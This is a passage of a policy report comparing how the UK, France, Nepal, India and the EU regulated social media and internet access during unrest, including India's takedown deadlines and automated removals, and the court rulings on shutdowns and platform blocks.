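Supporters of the protocols argue that false or hateful posts can help to start violence within hours, so a company that begins planning once violence has broken out is too late. About 50 organisations and individuals commented on the crisis measures, and the National Police Chiefs' Council and the fact-checking charity Full Fact were among those in general agreement. Two supporters, Full Fact and the think tank Demos, asked for a broader definition of a crisis that also covered emergencies such as pandemics. Narayan confirmed in a Commons exchange on 1 July (*Ofcom crisis response protocol*) that the Act covers misinformation only where it is illegal.

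Spiked's *Don't let free speech be the victim of the Belfast riots* (2026) predicts that the Labour government will use the unrest to gain more power over what people can say on social media. On this view, officials treat public anger about a violent crime as a problem of online speech because speech is easier to control than the causes of the anger. The dates count against the claim that the Belfast riots led to the protocols, but they do not refute the broader objection, because the protocols did originate in the 2024 riots and the review of section 175 could lead to what Spiked predicts.

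Some respondents to the consultation objected, more practically, that small forums would struggle with the cost and might close. Ofcom kept small high-risk services in scope, arguing that illegal content often starts on them before spreading to larger ones. It estimates that such a service would pay between £700 and £4,800 for the protocol itself.

The measures passed through Parliament under the negative procedure, which requires no vote and lets measures through unless either House votes against them within 40 days. According to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's record of the Act's implementation, Ofcom issued them on 12 October 2026 and they took effect on 2 November, more than two years after Southport.

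Ofcom obtained a more specific promise from one company through enforcement. In May, Ofcom (2026) accepted a commitment by X to review UK users' reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average. X calculates this as a mean over three months, so it could respond slowly during a week of riots and still keep the promise if it was fast for the rest of the quarter. The commitment limits this by also setting a maximum time for X to review at least 85 percent of the reports. X has since filed its first quarterly report (Ofcom, *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026).

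Rules on detection software have developed separately from the crisis protocols. Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom's codes have recommended that certain services use hash-matching to find intimate images shared without consent. Hash-matching compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of known images. It cannot find new images, so detecting unknown content generally takes a classifier. On 16 November, Ofcom submitted a further draft code on "proactive technologies" for unknown content, and that day it announced its new rules as action against child sexual abuse material. *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) lists the draft among several amendments. The draft had not taken effect by early December.

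Britain's clearest move towards requiring AI detection therefore came from concern about sexual abuse, not riots. This counts against the carry-over hypothesis. But a platform that acquires software and staff for one purpose can use them for others, and the crisis protocols encourage it to use whatever moderation technology it has.

### France in 2023 and New Caledonia in 2024

French police shot dead Nahel Merzouk, a 17-year-old, during a traffic stop near Paris on 27 June 2023, and riots spread across the country for about a week. President Emmanuel Macron blamed Snapchat and TikTok for helping violent groups gather and encouraging imitation. Ministers met the platforms and asked them to remove the most inflammatory posts and help identify users who called for violence.

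On 4 July Macron told a meeting of mayors that France might need to regulate social networks or cut them off when things got out of hand, though he added that nobody should decide this in the heat of the moment. Opponents on the left and right compared the idea to practice in China and Iran. The government's spokesman then spoke only of suspending particular functions, such as the Snapchat map that showed where videos of the riots came from. Suspending the map would have been a much smaller restriction than blocking Snapchat, and it would have removed a tool that helped rioters, parents and reporters. The riots ended without a shutdown or a platform block.

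France did not pass a law written for riots either. A digital security law adopted in May 2024 lets courts suspend people's social media accounts, normally for up to six months, but only after a conviction, and the government had introduced the bill before Merzouk's death. The EU's Digital Services Act, which includes a crisis mechanism, was also law before the riots, though it began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023.

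The French government went much further in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. Riots began there on 13 May 2024 over a constitutional reform that would have let more recent settlers vote in provincial elections. Many Indigenous Kanak people saw the reform as a threat to their political influence. On 15 May, Prime Minister Gabriel Attal announced a state of emergency and said the government would deploy troops and block TikTok. The territory's public telecom operator carried out the block, while Facebook and other networks remained available.

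The French government argued that rioters were organising through TikTok, that the app was popular with the young people involved, and that foreign accounts were spreading false information in a territory where people were dying. Digital-rights and civil-liberties groups replied that the state had shown no legal basis for blocking a whole service, and that most of what people watched on it had nothing to do with violence. TikTok said that neither the French government nor the local authorities had asked it to remove any content before the block. If that is correct, the government skipped the narrower measure that it would be expected to consider under a proportionality test.

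The block lasted two weeks, until 29 May, and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, later held it unlawful. Violence had eased by the time it ended, but the state had also imposed a curfew and sent about 3,000 police and gendarmes, and Macron had flown in and promised not to force the reform through. Nobody can separate the effect of the block from the effects of these other measures. People could also get around it by using a VPN or moving to Facebook, which makes a large effect unlikely.

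### Nepal in September 2025

Nepal's government imposed its ban before the unrest. A 2023 directive required social media companies to register with the state and name local contacts to handle complaints. Most large foreign companies had not done so. In August 2025 the government, citing a Supreme Court order, gave them seven days to comply. On 4 September it ordered internet providers to block 26 services, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and X. TikTok had registered and stayed available.

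Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli defended the ban as a matter of sovereignty. His government argued that companies that profit from Nepali users should obey Nepali law and answer complaints about fraud, fake accounts and hate speech. This is a reasonable demand, and a small country has few ways to enforce it against a company with no office there. Nepal had used a block as leverage before. It banned TikTok in November 2023 and lifted the ban the following August, after the company agreed to cooperate.

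Critics said the ban punished users for the companies' conduct. It cut people off from relatives working abroad, small businesses from their customers, and journalists from their audiences. Many young Nepalis suspected a political motive, because videos contrasting the luxurious lives of politicians' children with the poverty of ordinary people had spread in the weeks before it.

On 8 September thousands of young people protested in Kathmandu and other cities against corruption and the ban. Police fired on the crowds and killed at least 19 people that day. The government lifted the ban that night. Oli resigned the next day, while protesters burned the parliament building and other government offices. The death toll eventually passed 70. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, became interim prime minister on 12 September, and the president called elections for March 2026.

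The ban helped to start the protests, but it probably did not bring down the government on its own. People were already angry about corruption, and Oli resigned after the services had returned. The killings better explain how one day of protest became a revolt. The case shows that a very visible restriction can unite people with different grievances, which a quiet change in ranking would be unlikely to do. It is weaker evidence about how governments respond to unrest, because the unrest was partly a response to the restriction. The lasting effect on regulation was small, since ending the block did not settle how Nepal could make foreign platforms register.

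### Legal powers, capacity and leverage

France and Nepal blocked platforms, while the United Kingdom wrote rules about how platforms should prepare and let them choose how far to automate. The table shows that governments' legal powers do not match their decisions well, which counts against the simplest explanation, that governments use whatever tools the law gives them. The table also includes two earlier episodes in which the government kept the networks on.

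| Episode | Legal power to cut or block | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| England, 2011 | Yes, under the Communications Act 2003 | Discussed restrictions and dropped them |
| South Africa, 2021 | Only indirectly, through a state of emergency that it did not declare | No block and no new content rule |
| Mainland France, 2023 | Unclear | Asked platforms to remove posts |
| New Caledonia, 2024 | Disputed; the emergency law mentioned blocks only for terrorism | Blocked TikTok for two weeks |
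| United Kingdom, 2024 and 2026 | Yes, as in 2011 | Prosecuted users, then adopted protocols |
| Nepal, 2025 | Claimed under the 2023 directive | Blocked 26 services for four days |

Section 132 of the Communications Act lets a British minister have Ofcom suspend a telecom network or service to protect public safety. The government did not use this power in any of these riots. France blocked TikTok in New Caledonia on a legal basis that later failed in court. Legal power is therefore not enough to make a government block a service, and a government can block one in the short run without it.

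Differences in state capacity explain more of the contrast. The United Kingdom has a large regulator, a market that platforms do not want to leave, and the power to impose heavy fines. Nepal had none of these, but it could give orders to internet providers. This fits the argument, described earlier for African states, that governments cut access when they cannot get platforms to respond to them. It also suggests that some of the difference between governments that regulate platforms and those that block them reflects wealth and market size more than respect for speech.

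Capacity cannot explain the French decisions. The same president and ministries faced riots in Paris in 2023 and Nouméa in 2024, but blocked a service only in 2024. One likely reason is technical, since a single public operator could carry out the block in New Caledonia, whereas several private companies serve mainland France. Another is political, since the territory has about 270,000 people and a block there disrupted far fewer voters, businesses and journalists than one in Paris would have. Two episodes cannot show which reason mattered more. Both reasons, like India's local shutdowns, suggest that forecasts should consider parts of a country as well as the whole.

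### Cases in which governments added nothing

This comparison includes the United Kingdom, France and Nepal because their governments imposed restrictions or discussed imposing them. Choosing cases this way makes restriction look like the normal response to unrest.

South Africa shows that a government with weak leverage over platforms does not always block them, even during severe unrest. In July 2021, riots and looting after the imprisonment of the former president Jacob Zuma killed more than 350 people, many times the number who died in New Caledonia. People used WhatsApp and other platforms to call for attacks. The government had fewer means than Britain to make platforms cooperate, but it did not cut the network, block a platform or adopt a new rule on content in response. It deployed soldiers and prosecuted alleged instigators. A law giving the country's film and publication board more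 say over online content took effect in March 2022, but parliament had passed it before the riots.

The English riots of August 2011 allow a comparison with those of 2024 in the same country. Rioters in 2011 used BlackBerry's encrypted messaging service to coordinate, and Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that the government was considering whether to stop people from communicating online when they were plotting violence. Two weeks later, ministers met technology companies and said they were not seeking new powers. A study that began with the 2024 riots would miss this and might conclude that serious rioting in Britain reliably leads to new content rules. The main change by 2024 was that Parliament had given a regulator, Ofcom, a duty to write codes of practice. Ofcom could add a crisis measure to an existing code far more easily than ministers could have passed a new law in 2011.

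Adding two hand-picked cases does not remove the bias, because a writer with a different argument could have picked two others. A better test would be to list every episode of unrest in democracies above some threshold, such as ten deaths or a thousand arrests, and only then look at what each government did about communication.

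## Takedown records and the deadlines that make automation necessary

Takedown records cover quiet months as well as riots, so they avoid some of the bias that comes from picking dramatic cases. They also show how a government can get platforms to automate moderation without ordering them to. If officials send a platform many notices, set a short deadline and threaten to remove its safe harbour if it is late, the cheapest response is to let software carry out the notices. India's government built such a system in stages between 2023 and 2026, and in the last stage it also ordered large platforms to automate part of the work.

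### Two legal routes to removing a post in India

Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government block content. Gujarat High Court's *Vikas Vijay Nair Versus State of Gujarat* (2026), an order in a case about deepfakes, records the procedure as the state government described it. A ministry, state government or police agency submits a request with details of the content and the legal reasons for blocking it. An official, usually in the IT ministry, puts the request before a committee drawn from several ministries. The committee checks it against the permitted grounds of sovereignty, defence, state security, foreign relations, public order and incitement to related offences. The author or the platform gets a hearing where feasible. The IT ministry's most senior civil servant approves the order. In an emergency, that civil servant can approve a block without a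 hearing, and the committee reviews it within 48 hours.

Notices under section 79(3)(b) skip these steps because the section does not formally grant a power to block content. Instead, a platform loses its safe harbour if it fails to remove unlawful material "expeditiously" after a government agency notifies it. Gujarat's advocate general called section 79 a provision for allocating liability. In theory, a platform can ignore a notice and defend the post in court. A notice can cite any law, not just the grounds in section 69A. In 2023, the government authorised federal and state agencies, including the police, to send these notices (Sinha, 2026, *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*).

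The government had never applied the penalty as of March 2026. ThePrint's *No platform’s ever lost safe harbour despite cases of delayed compliance* (2026) reports that the Home Ministry told a parliamentary committee it had taken no action against any platform. When a company was late to comply, officials called a meeting. The threat can still work, because Meta has more than 500 million users in India, and even a small chance of becoming liable for what they post outweighs the value of almost any single video.

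The government added some checks to these notices in November 2025. Digital India, a government site, presents the changes as making removals transparent, proportionate and accountable. Under the amended rules, a police notice must come from a specially authorised officer ranked deputy inspector general or higher. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reports that the journalist Sachin Gupta received two notices through X that seem to break this rule, because they came from inspectors, who are several ranks lower. Gupta says senior officers in both districts told him they knew nothing about the notices.

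### The Sahyog portal

Officials send most section 79(3)(b) notices through Sahyog, a website that the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre has run since October 2024. A written answer in India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025), gives its purpose as "to automate the process of sending notices". Officials can upload links in bulk, and the portal passes them to the platform. According to The Wire, the unpublished user manual describes no independent review before a notice goes out and does not list journalists or content creators as "stakeholders".

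The central government told the Gujarat court that 524 companies had joined the portal by April 2026. Some, including Meta, had connected their own systems to it so that notices could be transferred without anyone retyping them. In *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*, Dureja cites a report in The Indian Express that Meta's connection lets its software remove flagged content without a separate human review.

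The government also told the court that full integration by every company was "essential" for meeting the new three-hour deadline. In saying so, it came close to conceding that the deadline depends on automation. The court told the platforms in the case to join the Sahyog portal, which X is challenging in another state.

The government has a real grievance. Between 2024 and early 2026 it sent one platform 94 notices covering 1,160 links. The platform formally answered 13 of the notices and disabled 864 of the links, about three-quarters. Members of the parliamentary committee had pressed for faster removal because faked nude images can spread widely within hours, and a woman in such an image gains little from a correct decision the next day. This is a strong argument for removing such images quickly, but a much weaker one for political posts, where the official asking for removal may be the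 person the post criticises.

### The 2026 amendments

The IT ministry announced new rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later.

| What starts the clock | Earlier deadline | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or government notice about unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes | 24 hours | 2 hours |
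| Ordinary user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |
| Certain urgent user complaints | 72 hours | 36 hours |

The Wire mentions reports that the government may cut the three hours to one.

The rules also cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video made or altered by software to look real. The definition leaves out routine editing, translation and similar uses, according to a summary by SCC Online (2026), a legal news service. Companies that offer tools for making synthetic content must block some kinds outright, including content that deceptively shows a real person doing something they did not do. They must label the rest and embed permanent data about its origin. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label synthetic uploads before they appear. No company could check the answers of hundreds of millions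 of users without detection software. The advisory the ministry sent before the October protest in Delhi mostly repeated an existing duty under these rules.

Large platforms must also now use technology to find copies of content they have already removed on official orders. Previously, they only had to "endeavour" to do so. Vengattil and Kalra (2026), in *What is Modi’s automated takedown law*, report that the duty covers "exactly identical" content and that the rules require human oversight and regular reviews of the tools for accuracy and bias.

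Hash-matching, the fingerprint comparison in Ofcom's codes, can find exact copies without machine learning. Meta describes its system as doing only this. If so, the largest documented surge of automated removal in a democracy is not an AI content control as defined here. But a lawsuit by the youth wing of the opposition Congress party suggests that Meta's software catches more. The party lists restricted posts, including a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute, that it says share only the name or photograph of its leader, Rahul Gandhi. Recognising a face in a new photograph would take machine learning. The party chose the examples, though, and officials may have sent notices about some of those posts individually.

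Exact matching can make mistakes too. A fact-checker who reposts a false video to debunk it publishes the same file as the person who invented the claim, so both posts have the same fingerprint.

### A staffing example

If a platform receives 10,000 notices a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the work takes 833 hours a day, or 105 eight-hour shifts. If the notices arrive evenly, the platform needs 35 reviewers on duty at all times. To give everyone two days off a week, it must employ 147.

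Suppose a riot breaks out and half of the day's notices arrive at once. Those 5,000 notices take 417 hours to review, while the other 5,000 keep 18 people busy around the clock. Under a 36-hour deadline, the platform needs no extra staff, because the remaining 17 reviewers can clear the burst in about 25 hours. A three-hour deadline would require 139 people for the burst alone, and because the platform can't predict when a riot will start, it must keep that many on duty day and night.

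| Deadline | Reviewers on duty at all times | Reviewers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | 35 | 147 |
| 3 hours | 157 | About 660 |
| 1 hour | 435 | About 1,830 |

Every row has the same number of notices. The shorter deadline raises the cost because the platform has to staff for the busiest hour instead of the average one, and the extra reviewers would be idle most of the time. Software can handle the busiest hour without extra reviewers.

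Meta's workload in India was lighter. Dureja puts the number of orders to Instagram and Facebook at about 180,000 from March to July 2026, or nearly 1,200 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 98 hours a day, or 13 shifts. Even if the true burden were ten times as large because some orders cover many posts, a company of Meta's size could pay for it. Meta therefore does not strictly need automation to meet the deadline, but the deadline makes human review expensive relative to its benefit to Meta, which is very small unless the company is prepared to refuse some notices. A smaller platform may have to automate. The policy researcher Kazim Rizvi says in The Economic Times' *Meta ‘mistakenly blocked CJP spokespersons WhatsApp account amid content blocking allegations* (2026) that short deadlines and the risk to safe harbour leave companies little time for legal review.

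The duty to remove copies is different, because no number of reviewers could search every post in India for them.

### How many notices and how many removals

Published counts use different units, and news reports often mix them up.

| Period | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2025 | About 111,000 | Items that the Home Ministry recorded as blocked under section 79(3)(b) |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | 2,312 | Sahyog orders to 19 platforms |
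| March to July 2026 | About 195,000 | Orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube |
| March to July 2026 | About 298,000 | Links that officials flagged |
| January to June 2025 | 29,118 | Government removal requests that X reported for India |
| January to June 2026 | More than 65,000 | Items in official requests that Google reported for India |
| July to December 2025 | 41,357 | Items that Meta restricted in India |
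| January to June 2026 | 5.44 million | Items that Meta restricted in India |

The number of orders rose about 200-fold, from six a day to 1,275, but the number of items rose only about sevenfold. The Wire gives a Home Ministry average of 290 takedowns a day for 2024–25, and the 2026 total of 298,000 links in five months is about 1,950 a day. Orders rose faster than items probably because officials used to put many links in one order. The platform in the Gujarat case received an average of 17 links per notice in 2024, whereas the 2026 totals work out to fewer than two. The sevenfold figure is therefore the better estimate of how much more officials asked for, though the two item counts may not cover exactly the same agencies.

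The figure of 298,000 comes from the government's fact-checking unit, as reported in Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). State governments flagged 82 percent of the links, or 244,000. Mishra (2026), in *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months*, gives 244,000 as the national total, but that appears to be only the states' share.

Meta's restrictions rose 130-fold in half a year, far more than official requests did. Vengattil and Kalra report that Meta attributes the jump to automated detection of identical copies, not to more legal requests. The 5.44 million restricted items work out to about 30 for each of the 180,000 orders. The two periods overlap only partly, so this ratio is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, but it shows how one mistaken notice can now remove dozens of posts. The fact-checking unit has disputed reports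 of automated blocking by Meta, but Meta's own disclosures are better evidence on that point.

Few other democracies come near these numbers. India and Indonesia accounted for about 96 percent of the 27.1 million items that Meta restricted under local law worldwide in the first half of 2026. All other countries together accounted for roughly 1.1 million. More than 20 million of Indonesia's 20.6 million items concerned gambling. Meta says it restricts content automatically and at scale under local law in only a limited set of countries. India is therefore an outlier in takedowns, as it is in shutdowns.

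### Whether removals rose with the protests

The carry-over hypothesis predicts that removals will cluster around unrest. According to Alt News, a senior official told The Indian Express that officials issued a significant share of the orders, especially those to Instagram, while the protests were gathering momentum. There were also signs of this before the deadline changed. More than half of the central government's notices to X after March 2024 cited disturbance of public order, according to Scroll's *Centre sent 91 takedown notices to X from March 2024*. Several came during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, including five that covered 56 links.

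But the dates suggest that the new rules caused most of the 2026 surge. On 25 April, before the Cockroach Janta Party existed, The Hindu reported that Meta had been complying with a large number of notices in recent weeks and was already restricting content automatically in India, among other countries. RSF's *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram*, which relays that article, concerns a post unconnected to any riot or protest movement. Meta's figure of 5.44 million also ends in June, so it excludes the July march on Parliament and everything after it.

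The protests may still have changed which posts officials flagged. Monthly figures by subject would show whether they did, but neither the government nor Meta has published them. The government's assurance that most takedowns concerned fraud and abuse is of little help, because it covers only the links flagged by the cybercrime centre, and the states flagged four-fifths of the links in 2026.

### The EU's one-hour rule

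The European Union has had a shorter deadline than India's since June 2022, with very different results. Under its regulation on terrorist content, an authority in any member state can order a platform to remove such content within one hour of receiving the order. The authority must normally explain the procedure to a company 12 hours before sending it a first order. A company that persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. If authorities find that a platform is exposed to terrorist content, the platform must also take measures against it, but it chooses the measures, and the regulation states that they need not include automated tools.

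The European Commission counted at least 349 of these orders from six countries by the end of 2023, or about 18 a month. A few on-call staff can meet a one-hour deadline at that volume, so the rule alone would give a large platform little reason to automate. The number has probably grown since, but it would have to grow enormously to reach India's 1,950 links a day.

The EU rule is also narrower, which should limit its use against protesters. It covers incitement to terrorism, recruitment, instructions for attacks and similar material, and exempts journalism, research and art. Each order must give reasons, and both the platform and the author can challenge it in court. When the EU adopted the rule, civil-liberties groups objected that governments define terrorism broadly and that one hour leaves no time to contest an order. The low number of orders weakens these objections but doesn't settle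 them, because platforms may remove borderline posts in advance to avoid receiving orders.

### The crisis mechanism in Article 36

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the closest European law has to an emergency power over platforms. It applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Commission can act only on a recommendation from the Board, which is made up of national regulators. It can then require services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess whether they contribute to the threat, take proportionate measures against it, and report back. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA* reproduces the text of the article.

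Those measures can include faster moderation, changes to recommendation systems and labels on synthetic media, so a decision under Article 36 could lead to AI content controls. However, each company chooses its own measures, and a decision lasts three months at most unless the Commission extends it on the Board's advice. DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* notes that the final text no longer lets the Commission declare a crisis alone, but argues that vague definitions still leave it a great deal of power. A wave of violence across several countries might qualify as a crisis, though a riot in one city probably would not.

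The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36. It must publish any decision it takes, so secret use is unlikely. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, when the Board did not yet exist, Commissioner Thierry Breton instead wrote to X and other companies about illegal content and false information, asking for answers within 24 hours. Ofcom's letter to platforms during the Belfast riots served a similar purpose. The Commission has also been working with the Board on a protocol for incidents and crises, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Governments with formal crisis powers may well keep using letters, which are faster and need nobody's approval.

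### What the records leave out

The EU has the world's most detailed public record of moderation. Large platforms must submit an entry to a database for each post they restrict, stating whether software found the post and whether software decided to restrict it. They do not have to report posts they remove on an authority's orders. The database mainly covers how companies enforce their own rules, such as those against spam and fake products. A high share of automated decisions in it would therefore be weak evidence of what states require.

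*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and that the platforms reversed about 30 percent of them. The error rate for all decisions must be lower, because users contest the ones they think are wrong, but nearly 50 million reversals is still a large number. Indian users who receive a notice about a "legal request" often have no such procedure, and nobody can calculate a comparable figure for India.

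Much of the Indian record is secret. The rules under section 69A make blocking requests confidential, and SFLC.in's *Inherent Flaws in the Procedure for Content Blocking* raises the question of whether officials can use this to hide an order even from the person it affects. Meta generally tells users which authority asked for a restriction, but not in India, citing "legal obligations and regulatory considerations". Surya and Usmani report that a freedom-of-information request about Sahyog notices went unanswered, and that only one police station replied to questions sent to the Delhi police. X no longer publishes current figures for India. It reported 29,118 requests to a court for half of 2025, more than twelve times the 2,312 orders that Sahyog sent to 19 platforms over a full year. The two figures may measure different things, but many requests evidently reached X by routes other than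 Sahyog.

Informal requests leave even less of a record. If an official phones a platform and it removes a post under its own rules, the removal does not appear among restrictions under local law. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) reports that the ministry's October request for Meta to review its recommendation system came on the day of the protest. That request was not a takedown order, and any posts that Meta demoted in response would not count as restricted. The offline messaging app BitChat, which disappeared from Apple's and Google's Indian app stores a week before the protest, would not count either.

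## Court rulings on shutdowns and platform blocks

According to the carry-over hypothesis, the checks on AI content controls will be as weak as the checks on shutdowns. In a democracy, the main formal check on shutdowns is the courts. Two useful measures of this check's strength are delay (the time from an order to a ruling on it) and compliance (what the authorities do after they lose).

Courts seldom end a short shutdown. About 71 percent of the events in the Internet Society's record lasted a day or less, so judges would have to rule within a day to end most of them. A few courts have ruled within two weeks. In December 2019, the High Court in the Indian state of Assam ordered the government to restore mobile internet, which the authorities had cut off eight days earlier during protests over a citizenship law. In 2014, Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled against a block on Twitter within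 two weeks, and access returned the next day. Usually, though, a ruling on a brief restriction can affect only later orders, so whether governments comply with it matters more than how quickly it comes.

### Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India

On 4 August 2019 the authorities cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines in Kashmir. The next day the central government revoked Jammu and Kashmir's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, petitioned the Supreme Court because her newspaper could no longer publish its Srinagar edition. The government replied that militants and hostile foreign groups would use the network to incite violence, and that it lacked the technology to block only parts of the internet.

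India's Supreme Court ruled on 10 January 2020, while most people in Kashmir were still offline. It held that the constitution protects online speech and trade, so a suspension must be proportionate, covering no larger an area and lasting no longer than the situation requires. Officials must give reasons and publish every order so that the people affected can challenge it. They may not suspend the internet indefinitely, and a review committee must re-examine a continuing suspension at least every seven working days. The court also rejected the government's argument that it had to block the whole internet because it lacked the technology to block it selectively. If the court accepted that argument, it reasoned, the government could justify a complete blackout every time.

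In Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India, the Indian Supreme Court gave no view on whether people have a right to internet access as such, because nobody had argued the point. It noted that the suspension rules set no maximum duration and left that gap to the legislature. It did not decide whether the Kashmir shutdown was lawful, but told the authorities to review their own orders and to consider restoring government websites, banking and hospital services at once. Bhasin, a newspaper editor, won on most of the legal principles, but the ruling did not restore her readers' internet access.

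### Compliance since 2020

The authorities in Jammu and Kashmir responded on 18 January by letting some mobile users open a whitelist of 153 websites at slow 2G speed. About a week later they expanded the list to 301 sites and extended access to the whole Kashmir valley. Social media stayed blocked until March. When a media group asked for full speed during the pandemic, the Supreme Court passed the question to a committee of senior officials led by the home secretary. Fast mobile internet returned everywhere on 5 February 2021. The restrictions had lasted 551 days, 392 of them after the judgment.

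The central government wrote parts of the ruling into law. In November 2020 it limited each suspension order to 15 days, though officials can issue a new one when the first expires. Rules from 2024 require officials to publish their orders with reasons. Compliance with the ruling has been poor. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation reported in 2023 that 18 of India's 28 states had shut down the internet in the three years after the judgment, and that 11 of those 18 had not published their orders. In 2021 a parliamentary committee found that neither the Home Ministry nor the telecom department kept records of shutdowns.

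The number of shutdowns in India changed little at first. Access Now originally counted 121 in 2019, 109 in 2020 and 106 in 2021. These counts are a poor test of compliance, because the judges had required states to publish their shutdown orders but had not forbidden shutdowns. Most of the states that cut the internet failed to publish the orders. Still, the requirement gave Indian litigants a dated order to challenge in court, which people in most countries lack.

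### The Delhi cases of 2026

The July shutdowns around Jantar Mantar led to a lawsuit but no ruling. SFLC.in asked the Delhi High Court to quash the Home Ministry's orders. It also asked for them to be published, according to Thapliyal's *PIL In Delhi High Court Challenges Internet Shutdown Around Jantar Mantar* (2026). Its arguments, summarised in The Pioneer's *Plea against Internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi HC* (2026), closely followed the requirements of Anuradha Bhasin. SFLC.in argued that the orders repeated the statute's phrase about public safety and public emergency without identifying an emergency, that officials had not considered less restrictive alternatives, and that six orders in seven days raised doubts about whether anyone had thought about each one separately.

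The education minister resigned on 25 July, the protest ended and the network came back. Because SFLC.in withdrew its petition two days later, the High Court dismissed it without examining the orders. Litigants gain little from arguing for months about a network that is working again, so cases about short shutdowns tend to end this way, without a court testing the government's legal reasoning.

In October the Supreme Court intervened over transport restrictions before the protest. Police had asked for 57 metro stations to be closed and long-distance trains to be cancelled. The Pioneer's *Contempt plea in SC alleges Delhi metro station closures, train cancellations* (2026) reports that on 9 October the judges called these measures "overreaching". They ruled out a complete ban on metro trains but allowed the authorities to regulate services proportionately. Accounts of the order mention no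 direction about the internet, and the mobile suspension began at 10 p.m. that night.

A lawyer, Shailendra Mani Tripathi, filed a contempt petition the next day, complaining that stations had stayed closed. Two judges heard it at a special sitting on Sunday 11 October and found a prima facie case, meaning that the allegations needed an answer, but they did not decide that anyone was in contempt. Roy's *Prima facie contempt case made out over Delhi Metro restrictions during protests* makes clear that the finding concerned the directions on metro and rail services, not the internet suspension. The court sent notices to the home secretary, the Delhi police commissioner and the head of the metro corporation, with replies due by 13 October.

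At the same sitting, the judges ordered the authorities to keep the internet running, let people move freely and not illegally detain peaceful protesters. The 24-hour suspension had expired the night before. Jain and Thapliyal (2026), in *CEC Protest*, note that these interim directions were subject to any law and order situation. That exception could cover almost any suspension, since the Home Ministry cites a threat to public order whenever it suspends the internet. Even so, the ministry seems to have regarded the internet direction as a real constraint, because it asked the court to modify it to allow lawful suspensions.

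A separate petition concerns the legality of the October shutdown, as Thapliyal (2026) reported on 11 October in *PIL In Supreme Court Seeks Scrutiny Of Central Delhi Internet Shutdown*. According to Open Magazine's *Delhi protest* (2026), the home secretary's affidavit in the contempt case centres the affected circle on Raisina Hill. Accounts of the shutdown have now given at least three different locations, a kind of confusion that publication is supposed to prevent.

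Several news organisations reported that the home secretary had apologised unconditionally. The Home Ministry called these reports misleading. According to IANS's *Oct 10 protest curbs* (2026), anyone answering a Supreme Court contempt notice must begin the affidavit with an unconditional apology before setting out the facts. The affidavits went on to defend every measure, so the apology was not an admission. At a hearing on 15 October, Justice Joymalya Bagchi said the bench would disregard the apology and consider the facts of the case, as reported by the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026).

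That hearing is the last reported step. No final ruling on the contempt notices or the internet suspension appears to have followed by early December.

The transport dispute gives a rough idea of what a court order can achieve when it comes before the event. Roy reports in *Only 45 stations closed, no complete metro ban* that the metro corporation told the court it had closed 45 stations, 12 fewer than police had requested. Even if the order kept all 12 open, its effect was modest. Ridership that day was about 3.2 million, compared with 5.8 million on a normal second Saturday of the month, and the corporation attributed the fall to the protest. The court's direction on detentions may have achieved even less. Jagran reports that police took away hundreds of people on the second day of the protests, after the court had given that direction, though some of those detentions may have been legal.

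### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

Civil-liberties groups and local residents asked France's Conseil d'État for an urgent suspension of the TikTok block of May 2024 while it was in force. The interim judge refused on 23 May, finding that they had not shown urgency, since the block was temporary and other social networks and news media remained available.

The full ruling came on 1 April 2025, ten months after the block had ended. France's emergency law allows the government to interrupt an online service only in connection with terrorism, which was not the reason for this block. The judges nevertheless held that a prime minister may go beyond that law in exceptional circumstances, on three conditions. The interruption must be indispensable for dealing with particularly serious events. Measures that restrict rights less must be technically impossible to take immediately. The interruption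 may last only as long as the government needs to find and introduce such measures.

The judges accepted that the riots were serious enough to justify a block, but they ruled this one unlawful. The prime minister had cut off the whole service indefinitely, until the disorder ended, and had not made the block depend on whether alternatives were available. The block had already ended by the time the judges annulled the decision.

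La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that had brought one of the cases, objected that the ruling amounted to instructions for the next block. The objection has some force, because the ruling recognised a narrow power for a French prime minister to block a social network during a riot, and it was doubtful before the case that any such power existed. But the ruling's conditions would have made it very hard to defend keeping the New Caledonia block in place for two weeks, because the government had apparently never asked TikTok to remove anything.

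The government does not appear to have blocked another social network during unrest. It did not block any during the nationwide protests of September 2025, but those were far less violent than the riots in New Caledonia, so they provide little evidence of whether the ruling constrains it.

### Collateral blocking in Turkey and Russia

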